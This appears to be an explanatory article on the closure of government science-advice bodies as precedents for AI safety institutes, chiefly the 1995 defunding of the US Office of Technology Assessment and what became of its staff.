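# Abolished and defunded science-advice bodies as precedents for AI safety institutes

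## Science-advice bodies and the ways governments end them

A science-advice body is an office, council, committee or post whose main job is to give a government or legislature scientific or technical advice. Examples include the UK's Government Office for Science and India's Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser. Some are a single chief scientist with a small staff, and others are permanent agencies with their own analysts. Governments have closed, defunded or shrunk a good number of these bodies. Since 2023, several governments have set up AI safety institutes, which test advanced AI models and study their risks. The earlier closures are the nearest thing to a record of what happens to this kind of body when its political support fades.

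### Advising, regulating and funding research

*Evidence-Informed Policy Making Glossary of Terms* (Allen and Hernández-Mondragón, 2026) defines science advice as the structured provision of evidence, expertise and analysis to inform public decisions. Someone other than the adviser makes those decisions. US law makes this explicit for federal advisory committees, the panels with outside experts that advise agencies or the president. Under the United States Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023), their function "should be advisory only", and the responsible official makes the decision.

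Most of the work of science-advice bodies consists of two tasks, which *Principles and Structures of Science Advice* (Gluckman, Quirion and colleagues, 2022) calls evidence synthesis and brokerage. Synthesis means establishing what researchers know about a question, through literature reviews, assessments and expert input. Brokerage means discussing with officials how to frame the question and, later, what the evidence can and cannot support. Some bodies mainly answer requests, while others look ahead, for instance through technology assessment, which analyses a technology's likely good and bad effects to inform policy.

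Advice bodies also differ in how close they come to recommending a policy. *A Typology of Scientific Advisory Committees* (Groux, Hoffman and Ottersen, 2018) contrasts the UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, which summarizes research without proposing a policy, with a European Commission advisory group that gives more prescriptive advice. Officials may find purely descriptive advice of little use, but they may resent advice that intrudes on decisions they consider theirs.

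A regulator, by contrast, restricts what people and companies may do, through rules such as emissions standards, and enforces those restrictions. A research funder pays for grants, scholarships and laboratories. Gluckman and colleagues note that governments took some time to separate "policy for science", meaning the management of public research, from "science for policy", meaning the use of evidence in decisions of every kind. Many agencies mix these roles, but the distinction matters for a body's survival. When a government closes a research funder, laboratories lose their grants and complain at once, whereas closing an advice body only stops reports that officials were always free to set aside. As the OECD's *Scientific Advice for Policy Making* points out, scientific evidence is rarely the only consideration in a policy decision. An advice body therefore probably has fewer outside defenders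 than a funder of the same size, though this is an inference from what the bodies do.

Advisers also face a trade-off between independence and access, which Allen and Hernández-Mondragón describe as a tension between being close enough to decision-makers to be timely and far enough away to be credible. The trade-off also affects whether advisory bodies survive. An adviser who works closely with one minister may matter little to the next, while a body that keeps its distance from everyone may have nobody in government who would miss it.

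### Authorization and appropriation

*Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of law that keep a government body running in the United States. An authorization establishes or continues a body and defines what it may or must do. It can be permanent or expire on a set date, but it supplies no money. An appropriation lets the body spend money from the Treasury, usually for a set period, and Congress normally passes appropriations every year.

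In an invented example, Congress passes an act creating an Office of Coastal Forecasting, with a director, forty analysts and a duty to send Congress a report on flood risk every March. The act has no end date. Through its annual spending law, Congress gives the office $8 million a year for nine years and nothing in the tenth. The staff leave and the office closes.

The act, however, is still in force. Congress may fund an authorized program at a lower level than planned or not at all, and Saturno notes that failing to provide money does not by itself repeal the duties in the underlying law. The March report is therefore still due, but there is nobody to write it. Officials cannot keep the office going with money Congress provided for another purpose unless another law allows it. If Congress changes its mind in the fifteenth year, it can restore the money without passing a new founding act.

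An office whose authorization expires can normally carry on if Congress keeps funding it, because an enacted appropriation is a sufficient legal basis for the program during the period it covers. The practice of authorizing first and appropriating second comes from House and Senate rules, which date from 1837 and 1850, and is not required by the Constitution.

A permanent authorization thus protects a body less than one might expect. Opponents of the Office of Coastal Forecasting could repeal its act only by getting a new law through both chambers and past the president, but they could end its funding by keeping the office out of one year's spending law. Because both chambers must also agree on the spending law, one hostile chamber has a real chance of stopping the money, even though it could never repeal the act alone.

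### How bodies end or weaken

A body is terminated when it stops existing as a separate organization, including through a merger. Who can terminate it depends partly on who created it. Statutory bodies are established by an act of the legislature, and executive-created bodies by a decision of a president, prime minister, minister or agency. In the US, Congress, the president and agency heads may all create advisory bodies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees*.

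Governments have at least eight ways to end a body or weaken it:

- The legislature can repeal the act that created the body. Bringing it back then takes a new act.
- The legislature can leave the act alone and provide no money, which is defunding. Congress did this to its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 and left the statute in place, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* records.
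- A president can issue an executive order abolishing a body that a president created. Statutes limit this power: under the Code of Federal Regulations' *What Policies Apply to Advisory Committees Established Within the Executive Branch*, an agency head has no discretion to end a committee that a statute requires.
- The government can merge the body into a larger one. The tasks may continue there under a new manager, or they may slowly lose out to the larger body's other business.
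- The government can remove the members of a committee and keep the committee. It may leave the seats empty or fill them with people likely to give different advice.
- The government can leave the top post unfilled. An acting head often has another full-time job, and may be poorly placed to argue for next year's budget.
- The government can downsize the body, which means a large cut in its staff, budget or access while it continues to exist. Access belongs with the other two because an adviser who cannot reach decision-makers cannot do the job, however many analysts remain.
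- The government can change the body's name or mission. A new name may mean nothing, but a new mission can put the same people and the same budget to quite different work.

Governments often combine these methods. A government may leave a directorship vacant for a year, let staff leave, and then cite the body's low output as grounds for a merger. Unlike repeals and executive orders, vacancies and lost access often leave no dated public document, so anyone counting closures will tend to miss the bodies that governments severely weakened without closing.

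### Four kinds of survival

A science-advice body can survive in any of four senses. The organization survives if it still exists as a separate entity with staff and a budget. The function survives if somebody in or near government still does the job. The staff's careers survive if they find other posts that use what they know. The work survives if the reports, data and methods remain available and people still use them.

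A government can abolish an advisory post but keep its function, as the European Commission did with its chief scientific adviser. The post lasted for the term of a single Commission president, and Gluckman and colleagues trace its end to concern that one individual had too much influence. The Commission then gave the function to a group of seven advisers with a dedicated secretariat. This was a termination if we count organizations, but it might be called an expansion if we consider only whether the Commission still received scientific advice. Conversely, a body can keep its budget and office but stop doing what its founders set it up to do.

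Researchers who study public organizations have had the same difficulty. Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017) reviewed studies of why some public organizations survive and others do not, and found that the studies tested different hypotheses, used different methods and defined termination differently. Kuipers and co-authors propose dropping the word "termination", along with metaphors of life and death, and studying "transitions" instead. Yesilkagit (2021), in *Termination, aggregation, or replacement*, moves in that direction by treating the three outcomes in the title as competing risks, a statistical approach in which any of several events can end the period under study. This is a clear improvement for people studying the structure of the state. But an analyst who loses a job in a merger may still find "termination" more accurate, which is a reason to keep the word and specify each time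 what ended.

### AI safety institutes and the limits of the comparison

An AI safety institute, whatever its current name, is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The US institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the institute's latest name, which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". The page lists tasks that include making voluntary agreements with AI developers, testing models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and helping to write guidelines. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), published in November, the center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its UK counterpart's budget.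 It had no permanent director, had lost staff and had stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems. Two former officials said that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared political pressure on its findings, while others thought that closer ties might bring it more prominence and perhaps more money, so the trade-off between independence and access appears here again. Some of the center's public work continues, and NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027 on its draft guide to evaluating "uplift", roughly the extra capability a person gains from using an AI system.

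The small number of cases limits comparisons between AI safety institutes and older science-advice bodies. Only a handful of closures are well documented, most of them in the United States and Canada, so a single unusual case can create or erase an apparent pattern. The countries also differ in how much a head of government can do without the legislature.

A more serious problem is how cases become known. The closures that people still write about tend to involve prominent bodies, open political conflict, and former staff or allies with the means to publish their side of the story. Groux and colleagues report that the US government used 916 federal advisory committees in 2006. Committees of this kind come and go all the time, and hardly anyone outside the field notices. Many end without hostility. The World Health Organization, for example, convened a panel on aircraft disinfection during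 the Zika outbreak of 2015 and 2016, and the panel ended once it had given its advice. US law treats endings as routine by requiring the official who oversees federal advisory committees to review each one every year and consider whether to merge or abolish it.

A collection of famous closures cannot show how likely closure is. Suppose that eight of ten well-known closures came within two years of a change of government, while another two hundred bodies went through the same changes unharmed. The risk to a body in any one change would then be about 4 percent, far lower than one might guess from the closures alone. Calculating the real figure requires a list of all the bodies that existed, including those that survived unnoticed. Famous cases may also make revival look more likely than it is, since a body with enough supporters to make its closure famous has more people to campaign for its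 return. Detailed cases are still useful for learning how a closure unfolds and what happens to the people and the reports afterward.

An expert committee can do much of its work with published research and meetings, but an AI safety institute needs access to models so it can test them. The US center gets that access through voluntary agreements. Companies could cripple an institute by withdrawing their cooperation, even if its legal basis and budget were intact, and none of the eight methods above closely resembles this. Testing may also give an institute some protection. The US center's tasks include checking foreign AI systems for backdoors and other hidden behavior, and a government that wants the results needs people with the skill to run the tests. But a test result usually concerns one company's product, so that company has a direct interest in who does the testing and whether the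 results become public.

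## How Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) advised the US Congress on science and technology from 1974 until Congress defunded it in 1995. The office closed even though the House of Representatives had voted to keep a smaller version of it.

### An office built for committee leaders

Congress passed the Technology Assessment Act in 1972, after nearly a decade of complaints that legislators depended on the executive branch for technical facts. The federal agencies that proposed new technologies also supplied the experts who testified about them. During the 1972 debate, Representative Charles Mosher said that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned", according to the Congressional Research Service. Some members objected even then that existing congressional agencies could do the job more cheaply.

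The act put the office under a Technology Assessment Board of six senators and six representatives, with three from each party in each chamber. The director sat on the board without a vote, and the chair alternated between House and Senate. According to the office's last *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996), the board decided whether each study could go ahead and reviewed every report before release.

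The chair of any congressional committee could request a study, independently or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. The board could also start one, as could the director after consulting the board. Ordinary members had no right to request one. Most requests came jointly from a committee's chair and its senior minority member.

A full assessment usually took one to two years. Staff worked with a panel of outside experts and interested parties, then wrote a report that laid out several policy options and the likely consequences of each. They left the choice to Congress. In the Statecraft interview *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*, Peter Blair, a former assistant director of OTA who later wrote a book about it, recalls that only the first assessment made recommendations. The office decided this had been a mistake and did not repeat it.

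OTA was small. From fiscal year 1985 to 1995, spending laws capped its staff at 143 employees. Budget documents from the early 1990s list around 200, probably because those totals included contractors. Its funding grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in fiscal year 1995, its last full year. Adjusted for inflation, its funding peaked in 1992.

### A budget of zero

In November 1994 Republicans, who had promised a smaller government, won control of both chambers for the first time in forty years. That December the Senate Republican caucus voted to recommend abolishing OTA. Senator Connie Mack of Florida had written the proposal with Senator Pete Domenici, and Mack then became chair of the subcommittee that drafted the Senate's spending bill for Congress. Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican on OTA's board, said that Mack had agreed to revisit the question on March 1, as Mack had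 done for the Joint Economic Committee, another target. Mack replied that Grassley had misunderstood, and that the Joint Economic Committee was different because House appropriators had agreed to save it.

Party leaders settled OTA's future through the spending process, bypassing the two committees responsible for its statute. One was the House Science Committee, whose chairman, Robert Walker, said nothing about OTA in open committee or on the floor. The House never formally appointed its members to OTA's board in the new Congress, so the senators alone served as the board until the office closed.

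In June 1995 Ron Packard, the California Republican who chaired the House subcommittee, brought to the floor a bill that gave OTA no money, even to shut down. Vic Fazio, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, proposed restoring $18.6 million. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican and former business executive who was in line to chair OTA's board, offered a cheaper substitute. It would have abolished OTA as a separate agency and moved its work into the Congressional Research Service, part of the Library of Congress, with $15 million and about 50 fewer jobs.

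Houghton's plan took $16.6 million from the rest of the Library's budget. Fazio explained that rescuing the office without raising the bill's total required taking money from the Library, because the bill increased no other agency's funding. He also promised to make up the loss in conference, where the House and Senate reconcile their bills. The House bill was about $26 million under its spending ceiling, which left room to do so.

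The Librarian of Congress, James Billington, apparently doubted the money would come back. Packard told the House that Billington had called twice in 24 hours to urge a no vote, and warned that the Library would lose 306 full-time jobs and a quarter of its cataloguing capacity. OTA's supporters now had to argue against another respected congressional agency as well as the budget cutters.

### Three votes in the House

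At 2:22 p.m. on June 21, the House voted 228 to 201 to substitute Houghton's text for Fazio's, according to the Congressional Record (1995). Members then had to vote on the amendment in its new form, which was normally a formality because the text was the same. Members told OTA that this time Republican whips instructed their colleagues to defeat it. The amendment failed at 3:05 p.m. by 213 to 214. The two roll calls show that 23 members switched from yes to no, while nine switched the other way.

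David Bonior, a Democratic leader, protested that the presiding officer had closed the vote while two Democrats stood in front of him with their voting cards out. The presiding officer denied it. Fazio later mentioned the grievances of two Democrats, Earl Hilliard and Thomas Foglietta, who had voted yes the first time and missed the second vote. With their votes, the amendment would have passed 215 to 214.

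House leaders agreed to hold the vote again the next day. Packard reminded members that Speaker Newt Gingrich strongly opposed the amendment, but the House adopted it by 220 to 204. About thirty Republicans joined nearly all the Democrats in voting for it.

Accounts of these votes conflict. The Congressional Research Service writes that the amendment to transfer OTA's money and staff "was not passed", but the House did adopt it. The Congressional Record for June 22, 1995 reports at 12:41 p.m. that the amendment "was agreed to", and the Senate committee's report on the bill, which the Research Service quotes, also treats the House as having adopted it. The mistake may come from the failed vote on June 21, or from the fact that the final law did not include the transfer. OTA's own account gives the correct outcome but places the three votes within twelve hours, while the time marks in the Record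 show that the first and third results were about 22 hours apart.

### The Senate and the conference

After the House victory, congressional leaders were still pledging to eliminate OTA in the final bill, according to *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995), a report published the following week in AIP's science-policy newsletter FYI.

Mack's draft in the Senate paid only for closing the office. In the full Appropriations Committee, Democrat Ernest Hollings and Republican Ted Stevens proposed to save it by cutting funding for the other support agencies by 1 percent. The Library argued that even a 1 percent cut was too much, and the proposal failed. Hollings tried again with an amendment on the Senate floor on July 20. Mack moved to table it, which kills a proposal without a direct vote, and Democrat Harry Reid joined the motion, according to the Congressional Record.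 The Senate tabled the amendment 54 to 45, according to *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (AIP's FYI, 1995).

The bill then went to conference, where Packard, who had fought the rescue on the House floor, offered to accept the Senate's position. Fazio moved to fund OTA without taking anything from the Library, but the motion failed on a tie vote. The conferees settled the matter on July 27, Steve Sternberg reported in *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters*.

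One chamber's opposition was thus enough to end OTA's funding, despite the House vote of June 22. Mack added shutdown money, which the original House bill had lacked. According to the Congressional Record, a House manager of the bill described the sum in September as $6,115,000 for an "orderly shutdown". The Congressional Research Service gives OTA's 1996 funding as $3.6 million, and the reason for the difference is unclear. The money covered severance pay and a closing team of seventeen, who archived the office's work. OTA completed a record 61 reports in its final fiscal year, sixteen of which reached Congress after the office closed on September 29.

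### Did OTA duplicate other agencies?

Packard's main argument was that OTA duplicated other sources of advice. The Congressional Research Service had a science division, and Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), had some scientific capacity. Congress could also turn to universities or the National Academy of Sciences. Democrats had made the same complaint before. In 1979 Senator Jim Sasser, who then chaired the Senate subcommittee, said colleagues' repeated questions about duplication made him doubt the need for OTA.

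George Brown, a California Democrat on OTA's board, replied that no other support agency had comparable expertise, used balanced panels of outside experts and interest groups, or answered to a board drawn equally from both parties. The National Academies usually try to bring experts to a consensus about what Congress should do, while OTA compared options. David Skaggs, a Colorado Democrat, pointed out that the other agencies had no spare money to take over the work. The same bill froze the Research Service's budget and cut GAO's by 15 percent.

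The Senate Appropriations Committee, which wanted OTA closed, also undercut the argument. It rejected the House's plan, writing that the purposes, methods and management of OTA and the Research Service were "quite different" and that a merger would substantially harm the Research Service. If the two were that different, the Research Service could hardly have been doing OTA's job already. The agencies did overlap in the subjects they covered, and Mack reasonably asked why a technology office had published a report on estimates of national health spending. But this overlap was a reason to narrow OTA's remit and a weak reason to close the office.

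### Were its reports too slow?

The complaint that OTA was too slow was stronger. Walker, the Science Committee chair, praised the quality of OTA's work but told reporters it was out of step with the "Congressional rhythm". In 2001 he argued that OTA's reports too often appeared after Congress had made its decisions. A study begun in the first months of a two-year Congress could easily appear after the relevant bill had passed or failed.

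Supporters answered that complicated questions take time. Patrick Kennedy, a Rhode Island Democrat, asked the critics whether they wanted an answer fast or wanted it right. This was a weak reply, since a correct answer is of limited use to a legislator after the vote. A better reply was that OTA's staff also testified, gave briefings and wrote short papers between reports. Mike Oxley, an Ohio Republican on OTA's board, asked in September 1994 what it would cost telephone companies to meet a new wiretapping law, and had preliminary results by the following June. During work on the Clean Air Act, Blair recalls, both sides of a committee could ask OTA's analysts how a provision would affect a particular state. A long assessment thus left Congress with people who could answer later questions quickly. But that benefit went mostly to committees, and a new member who saw only the publication dates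 would have had little reason to know of it.

Packard also said that OTA had refused to assess the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas that Congress had cancelled after spending billions of dollars. Mack, too, cited the lack of a report. Hollings replied that committees had to request studies, and that the chairs responsible already favored the collider and did not want it studied.

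Hollings's answer was incomplete, because the act also allowed the board or the director to start a study. But using that power could anger the committee leaders on whom OTA depended. When its second director, Russell Peterson, drew up a list of priorities for longer-term work, board members who chaired committees decided it would crowd out their own requests. OTA's dependence on committee leaders gave it willing readers but also made it harder to examine projects they supported.

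### The missile-defense reports and alleged bias

Accusations of bias went back at least to 1980, when the journalist Donald Lambro wrote that OTA's studies reflected the views of Senator Edward Kennedy, one of its founders. The most serious dispute concerned the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to defend against ballistic missiles. OTA published a critical background paper by Ash Carter, a physicist who later became secretary of defense, in 1984 and full assessments in 1985 and 1988.

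In a 1984 paper, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised OTA's quality controls but accused at least one OTA program of putting discrediting the initiative ahead of balanced analysis. It also reported that experts from the missile-defense program and Los Alamos National Laboratory had questioned the technical accuracy of Carter's paper. OTA's director, John Gibbons, asked three analysts to review Carter's paper. They commended it and advised against withdrawing it, but Heritage considered all three unsympathetic to missile defense. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms accused OTA of being obsessed with proving Reagan wrong.

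Blair, who worked at OTA at the time and is hardly a neutral witness, says that Carter's paper addressed only the technical question of whether the system would work, and that the evidence then indicated the original design would not. But Curt Weldon, a Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on military research, had no obvious reason to protect critics of missile defense. He told the House in 1995 that his subcommittee had just added $800 million for missile defense and had drawn many of its arguments from OTA's studies.

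The timing also suggests that the missile-defense dispute was not the main cause. Republicans controlled the Senate when the first two studies appeared, yet OTA kept its funding, and its budget peaked in real terms in 1992. In the 1995 debate, Packard said the office had done a good job and employed "good, solid professionals". Private resentment may have mattered more than these speeches suggest. Gingrich, for one, described OTA as a bureaucracy staffed largely by liberal Democrats.

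OTA's design also left it open to suspicion even when its analysis was fair. Democrats controlled the House from OTA's founding until 1995, so every House committee chair who requested a study in those years was a Democrat. The evenly divided board could check a report for balance, but the choice of topics depended heavily on the majority's chairs. A Republican could accept each report as accurate and still think OTA spent its time on Democratic concerns.

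### A whole agency for 1 percent of the budget

OTA accounted for roughly 1 percent of the legislative branch's budget. Blair argues that abolishing it had symbolic value out of proportion to the savings, because Republicans could say they had eliminated an entire agency. Packard similarly presented the vote as a test of whether members were serious about shrinking government and willing to start with Congress.

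Supporters replied that OTA saved more money than it cost. James Walsh, a New York Republican, said that one study of a computer purchase by the Social Security Administration had helped save $368 million. Such figures are hard to check, since nobody knows what the government would have done without the study. Even without them, there is reason to doubt that cost decided the matter. Houghton's version needed $15 million, and the House bill was already $26 million below its ceiling, so Congress could have kept the smaller office, repaid the Library and still met its target. A budget cutter could answer that Congress need not spend up to the ceiling, but then the purpose of the cut was to show restraint, which is close to Blair's point.

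### How Blair and Gibbons explain the closure

In the Statecraft interview, Blair gave three reasons for OTA's closure, without formally ranking them. The first was that OTA had no constituency among ordinary members. Its clients were committee leaders, and Blair estimated that the 1994 election replaced about a third of Congress. The newcomers did not know the office, and many of the leaders who did had lost their positions. Blair also cited the symbolic appeal of cutting a whole agency and the slowness of OTA's reports, a problem Blair thinks all advisory bodies share. Blair did not consider the missile-defense studies the most important factor.

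The votes only partly support the first explanation. OTA won 220 votes against the Speaker's wishes, so it had supporters among ordinary members. But much of that support was weak. Twenty-three members backed OTA when they had nothing to lose, then changed sides within an hour under pressure from their leaders or other sources. Saving the office would have required members willing to risk something for it, and those were mostly people who had served on its board or used its work in committee.

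Gibbons, who had directed OTA for much of its life, put more weight on political conflict. He warned in 2005 that a revived OTA would not be safe if its studies "repeatedly prove inconvenient to vested political interests". When an interviewer read this remark to Blair, Blair agreed that this could well happen in today's more partisan Congress, but he was not sure that it explained the closure in 1995, when committees still cooperated across party lines.

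If Blair is right, OTA might have improved its chances by serving more members and answering faster. On Gibbons's view, a more useful office could have been in more danger, because influential studies provoke stronger opposition. The public record of 1995 favors Blair, since the leading opponents mostly praised the work and called it unnecessary. But politicians who want to get rid of inconvenient advice have good reason to cite duplication instead, so speeches alone cannot rule out Gibbons's explanation.

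### Why the General Accounting Office survived

GAO lost far more money and staff than OTA ever had. The House bill cut GAO's budget by 15 percent, the first step toward a 25 percent cut over two years. According to the Congressional Record for July 20, 1995, Mack told the Senate that GAO would lose $68 million that year, about three times OTA's entire budget. He said a reduction begun in 1993 would shrink GAO's workforce from 5,150 to 3,865. By 1998, its headcount was 39 percent below the 1992 level.

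Yet nobody in these debates proposed to abolish GAO. Mack said he had asked its head, Charles Bowsher, how best to make the cuts, and that they had then worked out a plan together. OTA's supporters had offered a similar compromise, a cut of about a third, but Congress rejected it.

GAO's work probably helped protect it. Packard described it as the agency that finds waste, fraud and abuse, which made it useful to a majority that wanted to cut spending. Its size also mattered, because a partial cut to GAO produced large savings, whereas cutting OTA by a third would have saved about $7 million and left an agency that critics could still call redundant.

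The Joint Economic Committee was also small and had also been on Mack's list, but the House bill cut its funding by only 25 percent. Unlike OTA, it was a committee whose members were senators and representatives, and House appropriators had agreed to preserve it before the bill reached the floor.

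## What happened to the Office of Technology Assessment's staff

OTA still had its full allotment of 143 full-time employees when Congress defunded it, according to a notice on the Government Printing Office's website (Office of Technology Assessment, 1996). The staff list in OTA's last annual report has about 190 names, probably because it also includes fellows on one-year appointments and people who left during the year.

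About a third of the people on that list were support staff, including secretaries, librarians, accountants, computer technicians, a nurse and a courier. Most of the others were analysts, and more than half of the professional staff had doctorates. At least ten had been OTA fellows before joining the staff. One of them, Robert Friedman, was a fellow in 1978 and a senior associate in the environment program when the office closed.

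### Ten months of uncertainty

In its last annual report, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) described ten months of "a nearly physical sense of uncertainty." Even in hopeful periods, staff expected OTA to survive with 20 to 50 percent fewer resources and, above all, fewer people, so analysts had good reason to look for other jobs whether or not Congress saved the office. The staff had also just been through a reorganization that reduced nine research programs to six.

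After the conferees' decision in late July, the staff had about nine weeks left. Leary (1995), in *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors*, reported for the New York Times in late September that some of the 130 professionals had already left for other jobs. Most had stayed to finish their studies while packing boxes and sending out resumes. OTA's director, Roger Herdman, told Leary that many of them took pride in finishing. He also said a study of United Nations peacekeeping was too far from completion to be saved, but OTA did release a background paper on peace operations. Some teams met the deadline by narrowing their reports, and others by working overtime, which left less time for job applications.

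### Sixty days of pay

The July agreement included severance pay, but Congress did not enact the terms until November 19, seven weeks after OTA closed. U.S. Congress' *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995) provided severance as continued salary. People who had worked at OTA for the previous 183 days and lost their jobs because it closed could draw their normal pay for up to 60 calendar days, or until they found other work. Each paid day counted as federal service for retirement, leave and insurance. Someone who left on September 29 and remained unemployed had reached day 51 of the 60 by the time the law took effect.

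These severance terms favored people who stayed. An analyst who resigned in July to take another job would probably have received nothing, while one who worked to the end could start looking then, with two months of pay. OTA said the provision let staff concentrate on their reports until the last days, so the high output of those months probably reflects the severance terms as well as pride. Still, staff had only about four months between the conferees' decision and the last day of severance pay, which is a short time to find a specialized research post.

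The closing team, about one in eight of the full-time staff, kept their jobs for only a few months longer.

The act also shows why accounts of the shutdown money differ. The lower figure includes only new funds, and the higher one also includes $2.5 million that Congress let OTA carry over from the year before.

### No transfer rights into the civil service

Unlike congressional aides who lost their jobs in 1995, OTA's staff could not benefit from the Ramspeck Act, which let federal agencies hire certain former employees of Congress and the courts into career civil service jobs without the usual competition. People in these permanent executive-branch jobs normally keep them when administrations change.

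GAO's *Personnel Practices* (October 1995), a report on career appointments of former political and congressional staff, counted 552 appointments under the Ramspeck Act between October 1984 and June 1994. The number rose sharply in the years after each election, when members left Congress and their aides lost their jobs. Cabinet-level departments made 81 percent of the appointments and would also have been natural employers for OTA staff who had spent years analyzing energy, defense or health policy.

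On the day OTA closed, Representative George Brown told the House that its staff could not use the Ramspeck provisions: "In fact they do not even have active civil service status." Federal employees with that status can generally move to another career job without competing against the public. OTA's analysts had to apply largely as outsiders, however long they had worked for the government, although their years at OTA counted toward a federal pension.

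Brown did not explain why the act excluded them, but the likely reason is a rule about who paid their salaries. To qualify for transfer rights, a person needed at least three years in a legislative-branch job paid by the Secretary of the Senate or the Clerk of the House, according to a note on the former law reproduced on the statute-reprint site CustomsMobile. OTA had its own payroll officer, and the severance law refers to employees as paid by the office, so years of work there probably did not count.

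Congress could have extended the rights to OTA's staff, but in 1995 it was considering repealing them. A senator introduced a repeal bill in January, according to ProPublica's *Ramspeck Repeal Act of 1995*. In May, GAO told Congress that some people had taken short congressional jobs during the presidential transition to regain their eligibility, and had then immediately sought career posts. In December, less than three months after OTA closed, Congress passed a law repealing the provision.

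Many of OTA's staff might not have found jobs through Ramspeck appointments, even with the right to use them. Agencies made only 107 such appointments in the fifteen months to March 1995, according to GAO's May 1995 testimony, *Personnel Practices*. OTA alone had more full-time employees than that. The other congressional support agencies were also unlikely to hire many people because their own budgets were limited.

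### The claim that staff found good positions

The main evidence about what happened to the staff is a short passage in OTA's last annual report, published in March 1996. According to the report, "in general, staff members have found new employment in good positions" and working at OTA had been very good for their career prospects. The report adds that staff who had put off job hunting to finish their work were, to some extent, taking longer to find jobs.

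The chapter containing this passage is unsigned but uses "we" for the office. Its writers were in a position to know a good deal about their former colleagues, but they also had reasons to present the outcome favorably, because the report was OTA's farewell to Congress and a defense of its reputation. The chapter gives no figures for how many people had found work, what the jobs paid, or whether the jobs used the skills they had developed at OTA. At most six months had passed since the closure, too little time to tell whether a new job would last.

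OTA's closing team could probably have counted how many people were still drawing severance pay after 30 days, or at the 60-day limit. Staff who claimed the pay could certify in writing that they had no other job, and payments ended when they found one. The count would have missed people who took poor jobs because they needed the money, but it would have been better evidence than the phrase "in general".

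The remark that the search "is taking" some people longer also implies that not everyone had found work. If this was still true when the report came out, those people had gone at least three months without pay from OTA.

Staff who stayed may have been unemployed for longer as a result, but part of the pattern is explained by when they began looking for work. A person who starts looking in October will usually find a job later than one who started in June, even if both searches take equally long. The people who left early may also have had the best offers, in which case some of those who stayed would have waited longer for a job whatever they did. Staying had advantages too, because it gave analysts a finished report to show employers and preserved their right to severance pay.

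### Staff whose later work is on record

Peter Blair was one of OTA's two assistant directors when it closed. In December 2019, Blair was executive director of the Division on Engineering and Physical Sciences at the National Academies, according to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Experts Needed* (2020). The committee had called Blair to testify on whether Congress should revive OTA or expand GAO's technology work. In 1995, Senator Mack had named the National Academies as one of the places Congress could turn to after closing OTA, so in this case some of OTA's experience did go where its opponents had suggested Congress look. But Blair had been among the most senior people in the office, and the information about this job comes from a hearing 24 years later. It is weak evidence of how a junior analyst or a secretary fared in the winter of 1995.

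Eight people from OTA's final staff list worked on the digital archive of its reports, according to the credits in Office of Technology Assessment's *About this site* (April 1996). William Creager, who had come to OTA as a fellow in 1994, directed the project. The others included Susan Hoffmeyer, a graphic designer, and Vincent McCall, a systems technician. Other former colleagues lent rare paper copies. Some of the eight were probably on the closing team, in which case the archive was their last OTA assignment and they still had to find their next job.

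Vary Coates, a senior associate, was one of the lenders. In *Can The Office Of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?*, Coates considered whether the office could continue outside government. If it had, some of the staff might have kept working together.

### Earlier alumni and famous names

Several of the best-known people associated with OTA had left long before Congress closed it. John Gibbons directed the office for 14 years before becoming President Clinton's science adviser in 1993. Robert Cook-Deegan, a fellow in 1982–83, later headed a division at the Institute of Medicine and sat on one of OTA's last advisory panels. Henry Kelly, a former staff member, was president of the Federation of American Scientists, a science-policy organization, when it put a collection of OTA's papers online. None of the three is on the final staff list.

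Ash Carter wrote the Office of Technology Assessment's 1984 missile-defense paper as an outside author, so his later career is not evidence of what happened to the staff who lost their jobs in 1995.

These careers suggest that OTA attracted able people and that working there was compatible with later success. But Gibbons left for one of the most senior science posts in government while OTA was still well funded. The staff of 1995 had a deadline and were looking for work at the same time as more than a hundred colleagues with similar skills.

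By the archive's count, OTA had more than 700 alumni. Only about a fifth of them were full-time staff when it closed. A list of distinguished "former OTA staff" will therefore contain mostly people who left by choice or at the end of a fellowship, unless its compiler excludes those who left before the closure.

### Why public biographies give too bright a picture

Public biographies also overrepresent staff who went on to prominent jobs, and checking dates does not correct this. Directors, professors and policy experts tend to have biographies that mention earlier employers, but people who retire early, leave the field or spend a year unemployed usually leave no such record. Support staff are especially hard to trace, because even a secretary or technician who quickly found a better job is unlikely to have a biography online.

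Relying on public biographies can greatly overstate how many of the staff found comparable work. Suppose that 100 of the 143 full-time employees found it within a year, and that 40 percent of them have public biographies, compared with 10 percent of the other 43. A researcher would then find biographies for 40 people who had found comparable work and about four who had not, and might conclude that 91 percent of the staff had. The true figure would be 70 percent. These numbers are invented, but the direction of the error is realistic, and finding more biographies of the same kind would not correct it.

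A better study would start with a complete list of employees and try to reach everyone on it. By August 1996, xOTA, a network of former staff, had produced something close to such a list, a directory for all former employees that it planned to update every year. The network aimed to preserve the office's institutional memory and help members keep in touch professionally. If anyone has used the directory to survey the people who lost their jobs, the results are not easy to find.

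Interviews with former staff could fill some of the gaps, particularly on how long they searched for work and what they gave up. The online collection of OTA's papers includes interviews, but the one that the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Launches OTA Archive* (2008) highlights is with Rush Holt, a New Jersey congressman who was campaigning to bring the office back.

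## What became of the Office of Technology Assessment's reports and methods

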